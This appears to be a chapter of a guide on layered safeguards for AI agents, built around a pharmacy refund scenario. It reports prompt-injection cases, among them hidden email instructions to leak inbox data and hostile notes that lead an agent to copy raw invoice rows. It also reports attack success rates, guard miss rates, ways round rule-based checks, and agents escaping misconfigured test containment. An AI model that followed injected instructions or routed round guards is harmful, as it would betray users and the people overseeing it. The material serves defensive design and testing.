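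In the experiment with paid testers, the guard blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers blocked 6 that it had allowed. In prompt injection tests that Anthropic commissioned from another company, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in automatic mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without any permission checks, so the guard had almost nothing left to prevent. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative, because a similar automatic review in OpenAI's Codex cut the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%.

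Most of these figures come from Anthropic's tests of its own product, and "clearly dangerous" commands are the easy cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the guard detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" some work doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the work's history.

Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports much worse results on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks in managing software systems, where auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. Many of these never reached the guard because the agent made the change by editing a file. An operator should therefore check both how accurate the guard is and which actions bypass it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

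### Execute, ask or refuse

A guard that can only allow or block actions can't check with the user when an action is acceptable but the user may not want it. Safety Sentry, a guard that Chen and colleagues trained on agents' actions in real business software, can execute the action, ask a person or refuse. It also considers the user's stated preferences, so it might ask one user before deleting a file but not another. Preferences can't override a refusal, so an attacker can't plant a false preference to get a refused action approved.

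The guard gives each verdict a probability: p(execute), p(ask) and p(refuse). If refusal is the most likely, it refuses. Otherwise it calculates:

q = p(execute) / [p(execute) + p(ask)]

The guard executes the action if q is at least the operator's chosen threshold, and asks first if q is lower. Suppose the probabilities for a refund are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which makes q about 0.67. With a threshold of 0.5 the refund goes ahead, and with a threshold of 0.8 the guard asks first. The pharmacy can use a low threshold for address labels and a high one for payments without retraining the guard.

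The threshold trades off over-asking, which interrupts people about actions that could have gone ahead, against under-asking, which lets actions run when they needed a question. DeepSeek-V3 over-asked in only 3.7% of cases but under-asked in more than 57%. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right verdict about 70% to 73% of the time. Chen and colleagues report that Safety Sentry did better, but unlike the other models, it had been trained on similar cases.

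MAS-Guard adds the option of returning feedback to the agent so it can correct its action. This would suit the 42-euro refund, since the agent can reduce the amount to 8.90 euros without involving anyone.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends classifying actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. A third consideration is whether the person knows, or can find out, something that the software can't. For the pharmacy, this might lead to the following choices:

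| Proposed action | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the customer's order | Execute | It changes nothing, and the harness limits access to her record |
| Refund 8.90 euros to the original card | Execute | Code can check the amount and the card |
| Refund a customer who seems confused about what she ordered | Ask | Staff can find out what she wants |
| Refund to a new bank account | Ask | The money may be hard to recover, and staff can call the customer |
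| Send a customer's record to an address from an email | Refuse | The refund doesn't require it |

### What the person needs to see

An approval request that describes only the next action can leave out the reason to reject it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. A hostile note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the request looks fine unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the file.

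Eighty volunteers reviewed such requests using one of four displays. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions.

| What the display showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
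| The same facts as the log, organised around the action's effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last display first quoted the user's restriction, then showed the exact file and recipient. Next, it showed the combined effect of the agent's steps, which would be to send the auditor an attachment made from raw invoice rows. The reviewer could open the record of each step.

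This last change may have had no effect on unsafe approvals. After statistical adjustment, the approval rate for unsafe actions was 7.9 percentage points lower than with the log, but the plausible range ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, 7 of 30 unsafe actions were approved with each display.

The display also depends on software that tracks where each file's contents came from. In a separate test, this software detected 89.2% of violations. A reviewer is unlikely to notice the rest if the display leaves out the fact that makes the action unsafe.

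For a refund to a new account, the pharmacy's display should therefore show the staff member's original request, the amount, and the old and new account numbers. Above the buttons, it should state that the new number came from an email and that nobody has confirmed it with the customer. The harness should take these facts from its own records instead of the agent's summary. It should also tie the approval to that amount and account number, and ask for approval again if the agent changes either one.

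## Do several safeguards together add up?

A guard that misses one harmful action in ten is easier to accept if another check follows it. Engineers call this defence in depth, which means using several protections so that one can fail without anyone getting hurt. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which the chance that every protection fails at once is one in ten billion. But that figure assumes the failures are independent, meaning that a miss by one check doesn't make a miss by the next more likely.

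Suppose the pharmacy uses two guards in a row, and each misses 10% of harmful refunds. If their misses are independent, 1% of harmful refunds get past both. If the second guard misses half of what got past the first, 5% do. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula:

share that both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the misses, which is 0 if they are independent. In the 5% case, ρ is about 0.44. The second guard still stops half of what the first lets through, so it may be worth having, but the pharmacy would be wrong to expect it to stop nine tenths.

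Two guards can miss the same harmful action because they use the same model or similar ones. They can also miss it because of the input they receive. If neither guard's input shows that an account number came from an email, neither has a basis for flagging it. A false claim in the email that a pharmacist has confirmed the new account by phone can mislead the agent, a guard and a busy member of staff. Some harmful actions are also hard to recognise, so even very different checks tend to miss them.

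### Rules and models miss different actions

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often different safeguards miss the same harmful actions. It tested AgentTrust's fixed rules and several language models acting as judges on 560 harmful agent actions.

| Pair of checks | Each misses alone | Both would miss if independent | Both missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and Claude Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
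| Claude Haiku and Claude Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The second pair behaves almost exactly like the pharmacy's two overlapping guards. To compare pairs, Yang calculates how many independent layers each is worth:

n = ln(share that both miss) / ln(g)

where g is the geometric mean of the two miss rates. Two independent layers score 2. The rules and Claude Opus scored about 2.1, and the two Claude models 1.3. Using judges from different companies hardly helped, since GPT-5.5 and a DeepSeek model scored between 1.26 and 1.38, depending on how Yang counted requests for human review.

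A check's accuracy on its own is therefore a poor guide to how much it adds to other checks. Extra rules for cloud services lowered the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. But when Yang combined the rules with any three of the judges, the extra rules caught no additional actions.

These results favour pairing a guard with limits in the refund tool over buying a second guard, but they don't show that a rule layer is enough. The default rules missed 52.9% of 87 harmful actions from areas they weren't written for, such as cloud identity. Even if two checks are independent, one that misses half of all harmful actions will let through about half of those the other missed. Yang also found no detectable correlation between rules and judges, but that doesn't prove they are independent. Nobody in the test was trying to evade the checks, whereas an attacker who knows the rules can write an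 action that none of them matches.

False alarms accumulate too, because any one check can stop a legitimate action. Five independent checks that each wrongly stop 2% of refunds would together stop almost 10%. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured this with seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an old open model. The results for single safeguards suggested that all seven together would refuse 60% of legitimate requests, but they refused 83%. In every comparison precise enough to judge, estimates made the same way also understated how often attacks succeeded.

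### The safeguards around Gemini

Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes layered safeguards in a consumer product. In its example, a user asks Gemini why last month's electricity bill was $389. Gemini looks for old bills in the user's email, opens the electricity company's website and writes scripts to compare usage with prices. One of the emails might contain a hidden instruction to send details from the inbox to an outside link.

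Some of Google's safeguards are advisory, some are enforced, and others are statistical, meaning that software enforces a model's verdict. The labels in the table follow from Google's descriptions.

| Safeguard | What it does | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated virtual machines | Keep Gemini's browsing and code away from other systems | Enforced |
| Classifiers on incoming text | Scan emails, web pages and files for injected instructions | Statistical |
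| Checks in the model | Help Gemini treat what it reads as information, not instructions | Advisory |
| Rules for outgoing links | Restrict the addresses that Gemini can open or send data to | Enforced |
| Policy Guardian | Checks commands, scripts and file edits before they run | Enforced for fixed rules, statistical where a model judges unclear cases |
| Action Safety Agent | Compares an action on a website or in an app with the user's request and the steps so far, and asks for confirmation if the stakes are high | Statistical |
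| Handover to the user | Gives the user control of the browser at a sign-in page | Enforced if software detects the page, advisory if Gemini has to |

Only some of these safeguards protect against any particular danger. To leak data, the hidden instruction has to get past the classifiers, Gemini itself and the link rules. The classifiers and Gemini read the same email, so the same wording could get past both. The link rules check the destination instead, so they are more likely to catch what the other two miss, unless the attacker collects the data through a permitted site. The virtual machine helps little here, because the data would leave through a connection Gemini is allowed to use. It helps more if Gemini writes a destructive script.

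Google writes that prompt injection "cannot be solved by system prompts alone", and that it designs each layer assuming another could miss something. Before launch, its testers attacked the whole system with injections hidden in documents, emails and web pages. This is the right kind of test, but Google's post gives no failure rates for the system or for any layer, so readers can't tell how well the layers complement one another.

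### Results with and without safeguards

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), a report on the company's pre-release tests of the model, gives the success rates of prompt injections with and without extra safeguards. The browser tests added probes, which inspect tool results for injected instructions, and a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. The computer-use tests, in which the model operates a graphical interface, added only the probes. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded when the models used extended thinking.

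| Model | Browser, no safeguards | Browser, probes and classifier | Computer use, no safeguards | Computer use, probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% | 7.14% | 5.11% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% | 0.82% | 0.46% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% | 0.54% | 0.25% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0% | 2.25% | 1.46% |

In the browser, the safeguards nearly eliminated a large difference between models. An operator who had to keep using Opus 4.8 would gain far more from them than one who could switch to Sonnet 5. But although no attacks succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, they could still succeed in up to about 3% of such scenarios.

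Anthropic says the probes and the classifier "fail independently", because one acts on incoming data and the other on outgoing actions. That is a good reason to expect them to miss different attacks, but the browser results are for both layers combined, so they can't confirm it. The two tests also used different attacks, so the results don't show that the classifier is why the safeguards did so much better in the browser.

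The probes gave Opus 4.8 little protection in computer use. They lowered the share of successful attempts, but with 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios, the attacker succeeded at least once in 8 scenarios with the probes and 7 without them. VentureBeat reports similar figures for Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The rate after many attempts matters more for an address that anyone can email repeatedly.

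The quality of a safeguard can matter more than its presence. In earlier tests of Anthropic's Chrome extension, injections succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 8.0% of attempts with no safeguards, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The old safeguards therefore added almost no protection.

### Removing one safeguard at a time

Comparing results with and without a whole set of safeguards doesn't show which ones helped. *SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a harness whose four layers filter incoming text, check proposed actions, restrict tools and restore an earlier state after an attack. It compares this harness with simpler defences on 200 tasks, both without an attack and under five kinds of attack. The table shows the averages for an agent running DeepSeek-Chat in the usual loop.

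| Defence | Unsafe behaviour | Attacked tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.2% | 45.6% |
| Safety policy in the system prompt | 40.7% | 55.7% |
| Filter on inputs and outputs | 47.2% | 49.9% |
| Pattern detection and a model that audits the agent's reasoning | 46.8% | 49.5% |
| SafeHarness | 28.7% | 67.5% |

The advisory safeguard did better than either of the two filtering systems, probably because most of the unsafe behaviour didn't come from attacks. The unprotected agent behaved unsafely in 47.7% of tasks even when nobody attacked it, so a filter that detects attacks had little to catch.

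SafeHarness was the safest, but its agent still behaved unsafely in more than a quarter of tasks. An agent that stored skills in a memory behaved unsafely in 56% of tasks when attackers inserted a false conversation history. With SafeHarness, a two-agent team completed 77.9% of tasks, down from 86.5%, but it safely completed a larger share of the attacked tasks. The tools were simulated, and Lin and colleagues leave open how well the system would work against attackers who adapt to it. They argue that all four layers are necessary because each protects a different stage of the agent's work. However, they compared only complete systems, so their results don't show what each layer contributes.

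Other researchers have disabled single parts of a defence. In *Spider-Sense* (2026), switching off the check on an agent's actions raised the attack success rate by 29.9 percentage points. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) describes running every attack twice, once against the full defence and once with the relevant component disabled. In four groups of attacks, every attack succeeded once that component was off, which is strong evidence that the component had been stopping them. If disabling a component doesn't change the success rate, another layer or the model's own refusal may be stopping the attack.

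A layer may also go untested because an earlier one has already stopped the attack. *MutMem* (2026) describes three defences for an agent's memory, added in sequence. Without them, the agent selected poisoned passages for 94 of 100 targets. The first defence removed all of these passages, the second changed nothing, and the third had nothing left to act on, so the final result is evidence only for the first.

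The measured effect of removing a safeguard can depend on what the system does without it. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026) studied a gateway that sends doubtful inputs to a classifier. With the classifier off, the gateway has to handle those inputs another way, such as allowing or blocking them all. Depending on that choice, switching off the classifier changed between 12 and 674 of 25,000 decisions. The study then left the classifier in place but fixed its verdict, and found that its verdicts could affect at most 152 decisions. Because most verdicts had no effect on the gateway's decisions, replacing the classifier with a much stronger one barely changed the results.

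### Testing the pharmacy's whole application

The pharmacy should run the same tasks on the full application and on versions that each lack one safeguard. If two safeguards might catch the same attacks, it should also test a version without either. For example, it might try 1,000 hostile emails and 1,000 legitimate requests (invented numbers).

| Version | Harmful actions | Legitimate tasks completed |
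|---|---|---|
| All safeguards | 4 | 880 |
| No classifier on incoming email | 5 | 900 |
| No guard on actions | 6 | 905 |
| Neither classifier nor guard | 60 | 925 |
| No limits in the tools | 40 | 885 |

The fourth row shows that the pharmacy needs either the classifier or the guard, although the second and third rows might suggest it needs neither. Of the 60 attacks that succeed without either, 5 still succeed with only the guard, 6 with only the classifier and 4 with both. If the two missed attacks independently, fewer than one would get past both. The pharmacy could drop either one and complete at least 20 more legitimate tasks, but it would also allow one or two more harmful actions. It should keep the tool limits, which prevent 36 harmful actions and reduce the number of completed tasks by only 5.

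Testing with a fixed set of hostile emails is only a start. Testers who know every safeguard should also adapt their attacks to each version. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, a guard model let through 3% of attacks from a program that combined prewritten sentences. When another model rewrote the attacks, the guard let through 19%, even though the attacker had a thirtieth of the search budget. Another safeguard separated ordinary harmful requests from harmless ones very well but blocked none of the adapted attacks.

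Some tests should last as long as a real working day, so that they include summarised histories and staff who have already approved dozens of refunds. The pharmacy also has to decide whether a guard's request for human review counts as a catch. In Yang's tests, GPT-5.5 missed 1.4% of harmful actions if such requests counted as catches and 9.8% if they didn't. The pharmacy can settle this by sending the requests to its staff during the test and counting what they approve.

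The test copy should use invented customers and have no access to real payments or outside email addresses. In 2026, agents being tested reached real systems because their containment was misconfigured.

Developers should repeat the tests even when they switch to a better model. As a judge, Claude Sonnet 5 raised fewer false alarms than the older Sonnet 4.6, but it missed 95 of Yang's 560 harmful actions, while Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 in one run and 38 in another. The model may also change without the operator knowing. Yang requested Claude Opus 5, but Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches, and for 36 of them the only sign of the change was the model name recorded with each call. The harness should log that name and alert the developer when it changes.
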